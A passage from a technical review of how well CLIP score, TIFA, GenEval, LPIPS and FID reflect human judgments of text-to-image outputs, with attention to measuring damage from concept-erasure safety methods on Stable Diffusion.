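CLIP score usually agrees less closely with people's judgments when the images are generated. The HEIM crowdworkers also rated how well each image matched its description, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with CLIP score. If the relation is linear, CLIP score accounts for about 18% of the variation in these ratings, half as much as FID accounts for in the photorealism ratings.

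*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) compared images from four models with real photographs. Each model generated one image per caption for 1,000 COCO captions. Three people rated every image, including the photograph that belonged to each caption, from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the text.

| Source of the images | Human rating of the match | CLIP score (cosine × 2.5) |
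|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 4.78 | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4.35 | 0.78 |
| LAFITE | 3.73 | 0.82 |
| CogView2 | 3.55 | 0.68 |
| GLIDE | 2.96 | 0.68 |

People rated the real photographs as the best match for the prompts, but two of the four models had higher CLIP scores than the photographs. LAFITE is a special case because its developers trained it partly on feedback from CLIP. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had no such training objective but still scored 0.02 above the photographs, which is about 0.8 points on the hundred-point scale that most erasure papers use. At the bottom of the table, CogView2 and GLIDE have the same CLIP score, although people rated them 0.59 apart.

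Otani and colleagues concluded that CLIP score is saturated, meaning that good models already score as high as real photographs, so the score can no longer rank them. This matters for safety research, which often uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 as a base model. An intervention that lowered that model's CLIP score by 0.8 points would give it the same score as images that people consider better matches for their prompts.

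These comparisons are of whole models. For individual images, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected human ratings in *TIFA* of 800 images that five models had generated from 160 prompts. CLIP score had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the ratings and a Kendall correlation of 0.23. The Kendall figure is less than half of what Hessel and colleagues found for expert ratings of captions with the same version of CLIP. *Imagen Editor and EditBench* (2022) reports a more favorable result for images in which a model had filled in a missing region. The image that people rated higher also had the higher CLIP score in 68% to 76% of pairs, depending on the type of prompt. That study left out pairs with equal human ratings, which makes agreement easier.

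The weakest and most recent result comes from *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025), which compared CLIP score with experts' ratings of illustrations for simplified texts. The correlation was 0.13, or 0.17 after adjusting for how strictly each expert rated. It was probably low partly because the texts were hard to illustrate. One gives a football player's name, date of birth and teams, which no picture could fully show. COCO captions are much easier to illustrate, so 0.13 is too low an estimate for a typical safety study.

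### Swapped attributes

CLIP turns the whole prompt into a single vector, which loses much of the sentence's structure. The prompts "an orange square and a blue triangle" and "a blue square and an orange triangle" differ only in word order, but they describe different pictures.

Suppose an encoder recorded only which words occur, with one coordinate each for orange, blue, square and triangle. Both prompts would have the vector (1, 1, 1, 1). A picture of an orange square and a blue triangle would also have the vector (1, 1, 1, 1), so its cosine with either prompt would be 1. If the triangle were missing, the picture's vector would be (1, 0, 1, 0), and the cosine would fall to

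$$\frac{1+0+1+0}{\sqrt{4}\,\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

The score would drop for the missing triangle but not for the swapped colors. To detect the swap, the encoder would need separate coordinates for "orange square", "blue triangle", "blue square" and "orange triangle". The two prompts would then be encoded as (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and their cosine similarity would be 0.

CLIP lies between these two extremes, but closer to the first. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) gave CLIP photographs with two captions each, one correct and one with the attributes swapped. For a photograph of a crouched cat and an open door, the wrong caption described an open cat and a crouched door. In 28,748 such tests, CLIP chose the right caption 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A system that recognized the right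 caption in 24% of cases and guessed in the rest would do equally well. For spatial relations, such as whether a dog is behind a tree or a tree is behind a dog, CLIP was right 56% of the time. Another vision-language model, BLIP, reached 88% on attributes, so the task is feasible.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the weakness to CLIP's training, which rewards the model for picking an image's caption out of a batch. The other captions usually describe different things, so the nouns are enough to find the right one. As evidence, they shuffled the words of every caption in two standard test sets, and most models, including CLIP, became only slightly worse at matching captions to images. Further training on deliberately confusable captions improved the results a lot, but safety papers generally use the original CLIP models.

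*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) finds that CLIP's image and text encoders each preserve which color belongs to which object, so it attributes the failure to the comparison between image and text. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that the problem is geometric. It lists the conditions the vectors would have to meet for cosine similarity to reflect attributes, spatial relations and negation, and concludes that even perfect encoders could not meet them all at once. If that is right, a larger CLIP model will not solve the problem.

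### Small differences and different versions of CLIP

Within a single study, CLIP scores often cover only a small part of the range from 0 to 40. In *EPIG* (2026), a method for giving images a chosen mood, the average cosines all fall between 0.29 and 0.31. The *Moonworks Lunara Aesthetic Dataset* (2026), a collection of captioned images, has a mean cosine of 0.317 with a standard deviation of 0.025. With that spread, the average over 10,000 images has a standard error of only 0.025 points on the hundred-point scale. A change of a tenth of a point can therefore easily be statistically significant in a study of that size, but statistical significance doesn't measure whether people would notice the change.

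Two models can have nearly the same CLIP score but differ widely in how often their images follow the prompt. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) compared several models on prompts such as "a photo of a red bicycle". Stable Diffusion 2.1 had a CLIP score of 36.2, and a model called IF-XL had 36.5. Based on human annotators' answers, the two models scored 0.57 and 0.72, where 1 would mean that every image was correct. The erasure method TRCE lowered CLIP score by a similar amount, 0.26 points. The two studies probably used different versions of CLIP, so this doesn't show that TRCE did comparable damage, but such a small drop doesn't rule it out.

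The version of CLIP also affects which errors the score detects. Ghosh and colleagues had five annotators describe each of 1,200 images. They then set a pass-or-fail threshold for CLIP score and counted how often the result agreed with the annotators. They chose the best threshold for each task using the same ratings, which somewhat inflates the measured agreement.

| Method | All tasks | Counting | Position | Two objects with different colors |
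|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 77% | 60% | 79% | 72% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76% | 58% | 79% | 72% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 80% | 73% | 68% | 73% |
| EVA-02-CLIP | 60% | 61% | 24% | 32% |
| GenEval | 83% | 82% | 82% | 80% |
| Annotators with each other | 88% | 90% | 80% | 85% |

EVA-02-CLIP is the most accurate of the four CLIP models at classifying ImageNet photographs, but it is by far the worst here. ViT-H/14 is better than the older versions at counting and worse at position. The high figures for position are less impressive than they look, because so few images got the position right (7% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, by GenEval's count) that a test that failed every image would also agree with people most of the time.

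The erasure study *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) computes CLIP score with a high-resolution variant of ViT-L/14. Stable Diffusion 1 encodes prompts with ViT-L/14's text encoder. If that encoder doesn't distinguish between two prompts, the model may generate the wrong image and the score may not reflect the error. A CLIP model from a different source would at least not share the same encoder.

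### Social bias

CLIP's training data also contains social stereotypes, which could affect the score. Hessel and colleagues warn about this and cite a 2021 study by Agarwal and others, in which CLIP disproportionately assigned pictures of men to categories related to crime. That study tested classification, which CLIP does with the same cosine similarities that the score uses. For a prompt about a criminal, a picture of a man could therefore score higher than a picture of a woman, even if the prompt doesn't mention gender.

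This evidence is indirect and doesn't show how large the effect is on benign prompts. It still matters for safety research, because an intervention against nudity may change how often a model generates images of women, and the average CLIP score could then change for reasons unrelated to prompt adherence. The HEIM benchmark has a related problem, since one of its fairness measures is the change in CLIP score when a prompt switches gender terms or uses African American dialect. If the score drops, the model may have generated a worse image, or CLIP may be worse at interpreting that prompt. Lee and colleagues also collected human ratings for these prompts, which avoids the problem.

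### TIFA: questions about the image

Structured evaluation checks an image against its prompt item by item instead of relying on a single vector. TIFA, a method from Hu and colleagues, does this with questions. Their example prompt is "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean."

First, a language model (GPT-3 in the original version) splits the prompt into elements: dog, wet, standing, beach, next to, ocean. For each one it writes a yes-or-no question and a multiple-choice question, with the expected answers. For "wet", these are "Is the dog wet?" and "Is the dog wet or dry?" A second language model then answers the questions from the prompt alone, and TIFA discards any question where this answer differs from the expected one. Human checkers objected to only 7 of 1,000 remaining questions.

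Next, a vision-language model takes the generated image and each question in turn, and returns an answer. The TIFA score is the share of answers that match the expected ones. If all twelve questions about the dog passed the filter and the image showed a dry dog but was otherwise correct, two answers would be wrong and the score would be 10/12, or 0.83. For the orange square and the blue triangle, TIFA would include questions about the color of each shape, so swapped colors would lower the score.

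On the 800 rated images, TIFA's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIP score. The comparison slightly favors TIFA because raters were told to rate images by how many elements of the prompt were missing or wrong, which is nearly what TIFA counts. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* argues more broadly that researchers validate such metrics on images that differ obviously in quality and compare them against weak alternatives. Safety studies need to distinguish between images whose differences are less obvious.

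TIFA's errors come mainly from the model that answers the questions. Hu and colleagues had people answer 1,029 of the questions, and the best of five vision-language models matched the human answers 84.5% of the time. When that model's answer differed from the expected one, the error was in the image in more than three quarters of cases and in the model's answer in the rest. With the weakest of the five models, TIFA's correlation with human ratings fell to 0.49, still well above CLIP score's.

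### GenEval: object detection

GenEval (Ghosh et al.) uses an object detector instead of questions. Its 553 prompts are built from templates such as "a photo of a [color] [object]" and cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, color, relative position, and two objects with different colors. The model under test generates four images per prompt.

The detector draws a box around each object it finds and marks which pixels belong to it. GenEval first checks that the requested objects are present. For counting, it compares the number of boxes with the number in the prompt, and for position it compares the centers of the boxes. For color, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with gray and uses CLIP to classify the object's color as one of ten. An image passes only if everything in the prompt is correct. The overall score is the average pass rate over the six tasks.

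In the color step, CLIP recognizes colors reasonably well, but only after another model has identified which pixels belong to each object. Ghosh and colleagues measured agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On prompts with two colored objects, kappa was 0.01 when CLIP was given the whole image and 0.49 when it was given each object separately.

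Overall, GenEval agreed with annotators on 83% of images. The best version of CLIP score reached 80% and was slightly ahead on the three tasks that only require the right objects or one right color. GenEval's lead came from counting, position and two colored objects. On two colored objects, the lead almost disappears after correcting for chance, with a kappa of 0.49 for GenEval and 0.47 for CLIP score. This need not contradict the evidence on swapped attributes, because a third of the images were web photographs that a search had retrieved for the prompts. These had much lower CLIP scores than the generated images, and GenEval found none with the right pair of colored objects, so a simple threshold could reject them without detecting any swaps.

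GenEval makes mistakes when objects of the same kind overlap, when the background shows through holes in an object, and when the image is a drawing. Its detector recognizes only the 80 kinds of object in COCO, so it can count people but not the fingers on a hand. GenEval also needs prompts in a fixed form, whereas TIFA can use ordinary COCO captions.

### Aging judges

GenEval has become less reliable as image generators have improved. The best model in the 2023 paper scored 0.61, while *RAISE* (2026), a method that repeatedly revises an image until it meets the prompt's requirements, reaches 0.94. At that level, many of the remaining failures may be errors by the detector. In *EPIC* (2026), which introduces another method for improving prompt adherence, GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 of the method's images that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct. Because the auditor was also a model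 and checked only failed images, this isn't GenEval's overall error rate. The result is consistent with the argument in *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) that a fixed judge becomes less reliable as the images it judges change.

Recent benchmarks mostly use large vision-language models as judges. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), such a protocol agreed with the majority of three annotators on 348 of 365 questions, or 95%. Agreement depends heavily on the procedure. On 117 of the harder questions, a model that answered directly agreed with people 68% of the time, compared with 91% for one that had to base its answer on evidence from the image. Composition, or how objects combine and relate to each other, is still the main difficulty. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), it accounted for 53% of 168 disagreements between Google's Gemini and human annotators.

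GenEval's aging matters less for most safety studies than for developers of the newest models. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 0.42, far below the ceiling, and its images resemble those on which Ghosh and colleagues validated the method. The overall score varies by only about 0.01 between random seeds, so a fall from 0.42 to 0.37 after an intervention would be clear evidence of damage. The six task scores would show whether the model had become worse at rendering objects, counts, colors or positions.

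## Does a small LPIPS distance mean that people see the same picture?

A small LPIPS distance usually means that two images look alike, unless someone has tuned one of them to lower the score. A large distance is much harder to interpret because LPIPS compares images position by position, so it rises both when a picture gets worse and when the same objects move.

### Calibration on patches

To calibrate LPIPS, Zhang and colleagues asked crowdworkers which of two altered image patches looked more like the original. They collected about 484,000 answers, each taking about three seconds, and used some to fit the metric and the rest to test it. Some alterations were ordinary distortions, such as blur, noise, compression and slight warping. Others were typical neural network artifacts, or the output of real programs for tasks such as enlarging and colorizing pictures.

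Five people judged each test case. A metric's score is the share of their choices that it matches, so if four people chose one patch and one chose the other, a metric that agrees with the majority gets 80%. A person drawn at random from the same group would match a random choice only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. These are the results for pixel distance and for LPIPS based on the network AlexNet, where guessing would score 50%:

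| Alteration | People with each other | LPIPS | Pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distortions | 80.8% | 73.9% | 59.9% |
| Neural network artifacts | 84.4% | 83.4% | 77.8% |
| Output of real programs | 69.5% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Average over all six test sets | 73.9% | 69.8% | 63.2% |

LPIPS closes about three fifths of the gap between pixel distance and people in agreement with human judgments of similarity. AlexNet already reaches 68.9% agreement without the fitted weights, so most of the improvement comes from the network's earlier training on photographs.

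These scores measure whether LPIPS puts two distances in the right order, not how small a distance must be before people see no difference. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test closer to that question, in which people saw two patches for one second each and said whether they were the same. Metrics that scored well on the first test also scored well on this one (the correlation was 0.93), so pairs with a small LPIPS distance are more likely to pass for identical, but this test doesn't provide a cutoff either.

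### Changes in layout

In these tests, an altered patch generally shows the same thing in nearly the same place as the original. With this design, Zhang and colleagues avoided questions such as whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle.

A safety intervention can change much more than the texture of a patch. Even if the base model and the altered model start from the same noise, a dog may turn its head, move across the picture or become a different dog. The agreement rates above don't cover such changes.

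Suppose the prompt is "a dog and a ball on the grass", and one layer of the network divides each image into four positions. The layer has one channel each for dog, ball and grass, all with weight 1, so a position that shows the dog has the values (1, 0, 0). If two images show different things at a position, the squared differences there add up to 1 + 1 = 2. LPIPS averages these sums over the four positions.

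| Image | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Distance from base model's image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | dog | grass | grass | ball | 0 |
| Altered model, new layout | ball | grass | grass | dog | (2 + 2) / 4 = 1 |
| Altered model, ball missing | dog | grass | grass | grass | 2 / 4 = 0.5 |

The image with the new layout matches the prompt completely, yet its distance is twice that of the image without a ball. Real features overlap more than the ones in this example, so real distances are less extreme, but they have the same cause.

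Most of an LPIPS distance can arise without any safety intervention. *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured LPIPS between reference images and images generated from COCO captions. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.695, and the scores with each of seven safety methods ranged from 0.694 to 0.723. The unmodified model's distance was therefore at least 96% of the distance measured with any of the methods.

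LPIPS measured this way can also miss serious damage. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark of erasure methods, MACE's LPIPS was only 0.01 higher than that of Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting. But MACE had a CLIP score of 16.39 and an ImageReward of −1.88, while Safe Latent Diffusion had 25.47 and 0.02. This suggests that MACE's images had largely stopped matching their captions.

### Tiny changes that reverse the score

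LPIPS can also go wrong when the layout stays the same. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) used 12,227 of Zhang and colleagues' test cases in which all five people had made the same choice. LPIPS matched their choice in 11,303 of them, or 92%. Ghildyal and Liu then altered the closer patch with changes calculated to raise its LPIPS distance, shifting each color value by less than 4 levels out of 255. In 78% of the 11,303 cases, the other patch then had the smaller LPIPS distance. Changing a single pixel instead had the same effect in 82%.

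Pixel distance agrees with people less often than LPIPS does, but the first of these attacks reversed only 24% of pixel distance's correct judgments. The attack also worked against LPIPS on larger images, reversing 73% of its correct judgments on a second dataset of 256 by 256 pixel images.

In the reverse attack, Ghildyal and Liu altered the patch that all five people had found less similar, and in 60% of cases they could make LPIPS rate it as the closer one. An image can therefore have a smaller LPIPS distance than another that people consider a better match.

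The researchers did not ask new raters to look at the altered patches. Their claim that people would still make the same choice rests on their own inspection and the small size of the pixel changes. For a related attack that shifts pixels slightly, they also cite an earlier user study. The claim is plausible for changes of less than 4 levels. A single odd pixel could be visible in a patch only 64 pixels wide, though it would hardly change which patch looks closer.

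An erasure method is unlikely to produce adversarial patterns by accident if its developers never optimized LPIPS. However, patterns calculated against one network can affect another. In Ghildyal and Liu's strongest combined attack, patches altered to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS also reversed 43% of the VGG version's correct judgments. LPIPS is also sensitive to some accidental changes, such as a one-pixel shift of the whole image.

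### More robust versions

*R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) refitted LPIPS on the same kind of human judgments, but added an adversarial perturbation to one of the patches at each training step to teach the metric to match those judgments despite the perturbation. On patches with neural network artifacts, an attack lowered the original LPIPS's agreement with people from 83.5% to 70.0%, and that of R-LPIPS from 83.0% to 75.2%. On colorized patches, R-LPIPS did slightly worse under attack than the original.

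R-LPIPS has no formal guarantee, so its results hold only for the attacks the researchers tried. The original LPIPS lost far less here than in Ghildyal and Liu's experiment, which suggests that the attack here was weaker. A stronger attack might remove more of the benefit.

Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, do prove a guarantee, though for a different metric. LipSim learned to imitate DreamSim, a newer measure of overall similarity, using a network that cannot amplify small differences. If $d$ is its distance and $\delta$ is a change to the pixels of image $x_1$, then

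$$|d(x_1, x_2) - d(x_1 + \delta, x_2)| \le \lVert \delta \rVert_2$$

The right-hand side is the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. This length grows with the size of the image. In a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, raising every value by one level out of 255 gives a length of √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.5. LipSim's distance ranges from 0 to 2, so a bound of 1.5 rules out very little, even though few people would notice the change.

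The proof also covers choices between two images. LipSim matched 83% of human choices on unaltered images, compared with 96% for DreamSim. For changes of length 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, the share of LipSim's choices that were both correct and provably stable was 66%, 45% and 23%. LipSim did better against actual attacks, with one version still matching 80% of human choices at length 1.0, while DreamSim matched 17%.

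LipSim guarantees that a tiny change in the pixels can cause only a small change in its distance. This guarantee doesn't cover a new pose or layout, which changes the pixels far more. It also doesn't prove that two pictures look the same when the distance between them is small.

### Erased styles

LPIPS is plausibly better than CLIP at measuring artistic style, because its early layers respond to texture. According to *EGLOCE* (2026), CLIP largely misses details such as Van Gogh's brushstrokes. *TEA* (2026), which introduces an erasure method, combines the two usual distances into one score by subtracting the distance for other artists from the distance for the erased artist, so a higher score is better.

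The subtraction hides how much a method damages the other artists' images. A method with distances of 0.40 for the erased artist and 0.10 for the others scores 0.30. A method with distances of 0.60 and 0.30 gets the same score, although its distance for the other artists is three times as large.

Researchers don't agree on whether a low or high LPIPS distance is better for an erased artist. *EGLOCE* treats a lower distance for the erased artist as a sign that the image "deviates more from the original image", and *CASteer* (2025) describes the goal as a low distance for the erased artist and a high one for the others. If the comparison is with the original model's images, both have the erased artist backwards, because a method that did nothing would get a perfect zero. These may be slips in wording, but readers should check what each paper compares before relying on its ranking.

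*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) recommends LPIPS only as a complement to CLIP score, because LPIPS may be worse at verifying that a concept is present. It also avoids human evaluation, on the grounds that it is expensive and easily biased.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced ESD, reports a human study of erased artistic styles in which 13 participants gave about 170 ratings each. For each rating, they saw five real works by an artist and one other image, and scored from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made that image.

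| Further image | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Another real work by the artist | 3.85 |
| Work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Stable Diffusion's imitation | 3.21 |
| Imitation after ESD | 1.12 |
| Imitation after Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 |
| Imitation with the artist's name as a negative prompt | 2.22 |

The low rating for ESD is good evidence that the style was gone. Participants also rated images in the styles of artists whose styles had not been erased, and were most likely to think these were genuine after ESD. But these averages don't validate LPIPS, since they don't show whether images with a larger LPIPS distance lost more of the style. Many prompts named no subject (e.g. "Art by [artist]"), so the ratings can't show whether a requested subject, such as a lake, would have survived.

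A better test would use prompts with both a subject and a style, and have people rate each separately. Researchers could then check whether LPIPS correlates with the style ratings among images that still show the subject.

### Unchanged benign images

When the base and altered models start from the same noise, a very small average LPIPS distance on benign prompts is reasonable evidence that most images look much the same from both models.

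The closest human evidence comes from *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021), in which crowdworkers matched an image reconstructed from a neural network's internal features to one of two other images. LPIPS was used for the same task. On small CIFAR10 images, ranking five networks by how often the expected match was made gave the same order for people and LPIPS, which supports using LPIPS to compare methods. But the match rates differed widely. For one network, the rate was 39% for people and 4% for LPIPS.

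The LPIPS distance can be small even when part of the picture has changed a lot, because LPIPS averages the differences across each layer. Suppose the altered model replaces a face that covers 2% of the positions in one layer. With weights of 1, the squared difference at each position is at most 2, so the face adds no more than 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 to that layer's average. A viewer might still notice the new face immediately. Deeper layers respond to larger areas of the image, so the change affects a larger share of their positions, but averaging still dilutes it.

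If an intervention is meant to change only part of an image, researchers can measure the rest separately. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) does this for erased identities by detecting the face and blacking it out in both images before computing LPIPS, so the change to the face doesn't count as damage. But the blacked-out region still counts toward the average as a perfect match, so a larger face lowers the distance even if the background has changed just as much. Dividing by the visible area would largely correct this.

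### Watermarks and protective noise

A watermark hides a signal in an image, for example to mark it as generated. Protective noise slightly changes an image to make it harder for a model to imitate or edit. Both should be hard to see, and developers can use LPIPS to limit how visible they are. These uses are closer than style erasure to Zhang and colleagues' experiments, because the layout stays the same and the distortions they tested included several kinds of noise.

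Ghildyal and Liu and the R-LPIPS paper both cite work by Laidlaw and others, who found that LPIPS correlated well with people's opinions of images containing noise designed to fool neural networks. The R-LPIPS paper takes from that work a threshold of 0.5, above which people can see the difference. In its own test, adding noise raised the distance above 0.5 for nearly every image, although the noise changed each pixel value by at most 0.05 and the researchers considered it nearly invisible.

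The threshold may not even apply to ordinary LPIPS scores. The attacks from Laidlaw and others limit the length of the difference between features, while the standard formula squares that length, so 0.5 would become 0.25.

The opposite error, a small LPIPS distance between images that people can tell apart, is worse for a developer who wants to keep noise invisible. An optimizer that searches for strong noise under an LPIPS limit may find noise that causes this error. The reverse attack on patches shows that such errors are possible, but not how often they occur in watermarking or image protection. Developers can check by showing people the original and the protected image at full size and asking whether they are the same. Including some identical pairs would show how often people report a difference that isn't there.

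## What do FID and CLIP score miss after a safety intervention?

FID and CLIP score usually reveal a collapse after a safety intervention, but they can make smaller losses look negligible. FID often stays level while a model gets worse at following prompts. CLIP score tends to fall when it should, but by amounts that are easy to dismiss. Averaging either score over COCO captions also hides much of the damage to concepts that resemble the erased one.

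### Ten models under TIFA

Yousaf and colleagues based their criticism on DES, a method that retrains Stable Diffusion's text encoder to move the vectors of unsafe prompts toward those of safe ones. DES lowered the average flag rate on five sets of risky prompts from 67.6% to 1.0%. The usual metrics showed little loss on COCO captions, where FID improved from 17.23 to 16.23 and CLIP score fell from 26.5 to 25.5.

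The researchers then ran TIFA, which checks images using questions about their content. They generated one image for each of its 4,081 prompts and had a vision-language model, Qwen-3-32B, answer 25,829 questions. The base model scored 76.3 out of 100 and DES scored 71.6, a relative drop of 6.2%. TIFA has about six questions per prompt, so the drop amounts to roughly three more wrong answers for every ten images.

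DES lowered the score by 13.0 points on food (from 84.1 to 71.1), 9.1 on materials, 4.3 on counting and only 1.2 on spatial relations. Yousaf and colleagues emphasize counts, attributes and relations, but the largest drop was on food, which is outside those categories.

SAGE's developers ran the same tests on eight other altered models, including one made with SAGE. They also used GenEval, which relies on an object detector, but left out two of its six tasks because the base model nearly always fails them.

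| Model | TIFA | GenEval (four tasks) | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 76.3 | 60.8 | 26.5 | 17.23 |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 59.8 | 26.4 | 15.93 |
| RECE | 74.8 | 56.2 | 26.0 | 17.51 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 73.9 | 58.4 | 25.5 | 21.85 |
| DES | 71.6 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 16.23 |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 46.7 | 24.6 | 21.69 |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 54.2 | 23.9 | 20.67 |
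| MACE | 62.6 | 36.2 | 23.8 | 24.87 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.7 | 39.5 | 22.4 | 32.31 |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 39.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 |

Yousaf and colleagues argue that FID and CLIP score create an "illusion of high utility", but their table only partly supports this. CLIP score ranks the ten models in the same order as TIFA apart from one tie, a rank correlation of about 1.0. FID's correlation with TIFA is 0.83. FID ranks DES above the base model and Safe Latent Diffusion seventh, while TIFA ranks Safe Latent Diffusion fourth. The correlations with GenEval are about 0.91 for CLIP score and 0.79 for FID.

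CLIP score detected the damage from DES but did not show how large it was. DES and Safe Latent Diffusion each lowered CLIP score by one point, but DES lowered TIFA by 4.7 points and Safe Latent Diffusion by 2.4. AdvUnlearn and MACE differ by 0.1 on CLIP score but by 18 points on GenEval. STEREO lowered CLIP score less than AdvUnlearn did but lowered GenEval more than twice as much, with its success rate on prompts for two objects falling from 34.9% to 17.2%.

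The near-perfect ordering also depends on how different the ten models are. Yousaf and colleagues tested partial versions of SAGE, which has two components. The model scored 76.0 on TIFA and 26.2 on CLIP score with only one component, and 75.4 and 26.4 with both. A developer who chose by CLIP score would therefore have picked the version that did slightly worse on TIFA. The 0.6-point TIFA gap may be noise, but developers often choose between versions that are about this close.

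No people rated these images, and the evidence that TIFA agrees with human ratings comes from an earlier version that used a different model to answer the questions. But Qwen's mistakes affect every row of the table, so they should largely cancel out when the models are compared. GenEval, which doesn't use Qwen, also shows losses for all nine altered models. A loss on TIFA is therefore good evidence that the images match their prompts less well, but it doesn't show how much users would mind.

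The damage was greater on longer prompts. On 100 prompts averaging 66 words, GPT-4o gave the base model a score of 56.1 and DES 44.5, a relative drop of 21%. Each COCO caption is a single short sentence, so even a perfect judge of COCO images would miss this damage.

### Contracted prompt embeddings

Yousaf and colleagues attribute the losses to "semantic collapse", a change in how the text encoder arranges harmless prompts. The denoising network can only draw distinctions that the prompts' embeddings (vectors) preserve. If safety training pushes the embeddings closer together, "three dogs" and "two golden retrievers" become harder for the network to tell apart.

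To measure the contraction, they scale the embeddings $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(B)}$ of $B$ benign prompts to length 1 and compute their average squared distance from their mean $\bar z$:

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \left\lVert z^{(i)} - \bar z \right\rVert_2^2, \qquad R_s = \frac{S_{\text{altered}}}{S_{\text{base}}}$$

A spread ratio $R_s$ below 1 means that the embeddings have moved closer together. Because every vector has length 1, the spread $S$ equals $1 - \lVert \bar z \rVert^2$. If two prompts have embeddings at right angles, their mean has a squared length of 0.5, so the spread is also 0.5. If safety training narrows the angle to 60 degrees, the squared length of the mean rises to 0.75 and the spread falls to 0.25, which gives a spread ratio of 0.5.

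Prompts can also change position relative to one another without moving closer together overall. The researchers therefore list each prompt's nearest neighbors before and after the intervention, then divide the number of neighbors on both lists by the number on at least one. If four of five neighbors stay the same, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67.

DES had a spread ratio of 0.80 and AdvUnlearn 0.72, and AdvUnlearn also lost more on TIFA. Across TIFA's eleven categories, DES lost more in those whose embeddings changed more. The size of its loss correlated with the spread ratio at −0.86 and with the neighbor overlap at −0.90. Food had the lowest spread ratio, 0.68, and by far the largest loss, and a single extreme category can account for much of a correlation over eleven points.

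Training experiments provide stronger evidence. SAGE adds two penalties to DES, one for reducing the spread and one for disturbing the similarities between neighboring prompts. The spread penalty alone raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5, and the neighbor penalty alone raised it to 76.0, almost the base model's score. Both penalties also keep the encoder closer to its original state in general, so the experiments don't prove that preserving spread and neighbor similarities caused the gains. They do show that most of the TIFA loss was avoidable, since SAGE's average flag rate was still only 1.2%. The recovery was less complete on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where SAGE lost 3.4 TIFA points.

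This explanation covers only methods that change the text encoder. MACE, RECE and STEREO alter the denoising network instead, and Safe Latent Diffusion only steers it during sampling. Contracted embeddings therefore can't explain why MACE lost 13.7 points on TIFA, and researchers who measure only the spread ratio would miss such a loss.

### Seventeen ways to remove nudity

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with other methods and another benchmark in *Erasure or Erosion?*. They compared 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 altered to remove nudity, using T2I-CompBench++. This benchmark uses prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog" and scores the images on colors, shapes, textures, counts and spatial relations.

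They also ran two tests closer to the erased concept. For one, they took 200 I2P prompts that elicit nudity and had a language model rewrite them without it, so that "a naked man" became "a man". A question-answering model then scored how well the images matched. For the other, they computed CLIP score on neutral prompts from Six-CD, an existing erasure benchmark. These are the results for six of the 17 models:

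| Model | FID on COCO | T2I-CompBench++ average | Rewritten I2P prompts | CLIP score on neutral Six-CD prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.87 | 0.321 | 0.273 | 0.247 |
| SPM | 18.04 | 0.322 | 0.265 | 0.243 |
| EAP | 17.46 | 0.299 | 0.265 | 0.233 |
| ResAlign-s | 18.66 | 0.303 | 0.160 | 0.209 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18.48 | 0.203 | 0.097 | 0.189 |
| SalUn | 22.97 | 0.166 | 0.070 | 0.201 |
| EraseDiff | 73.11 | 0.052 | 0.020 | 0.140 |

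AdvUnlearn's FID is only 0.61 above the base model's, yet its T2I-CompBench++ average is 36.6% lower. Fourteen of the 17 altered models had an FID between 17.46 and 19.10. Among these 14, the change in T2I-CompBench++ average ranged from a 1.2% gain to AdvUnlearn's 36.6% drop.

In the published figures, the rank correlation between FID and T2I-CompBench++ is 0.60 across the base model and the 17 altered ones. It falls to 0.31 without the three models that did worst on the benchmark (SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff). Much of FID's agreement with the benchmark therefore comes from models whose failure would be obvious from a handful of images. CLIP score on the Six-CD prompts has a correlation of 0.90 with the benchmark, and about 0.83 without those three models. CLIP score ranks altered models much better than FID does, as in Yousaf and colleagues' table.

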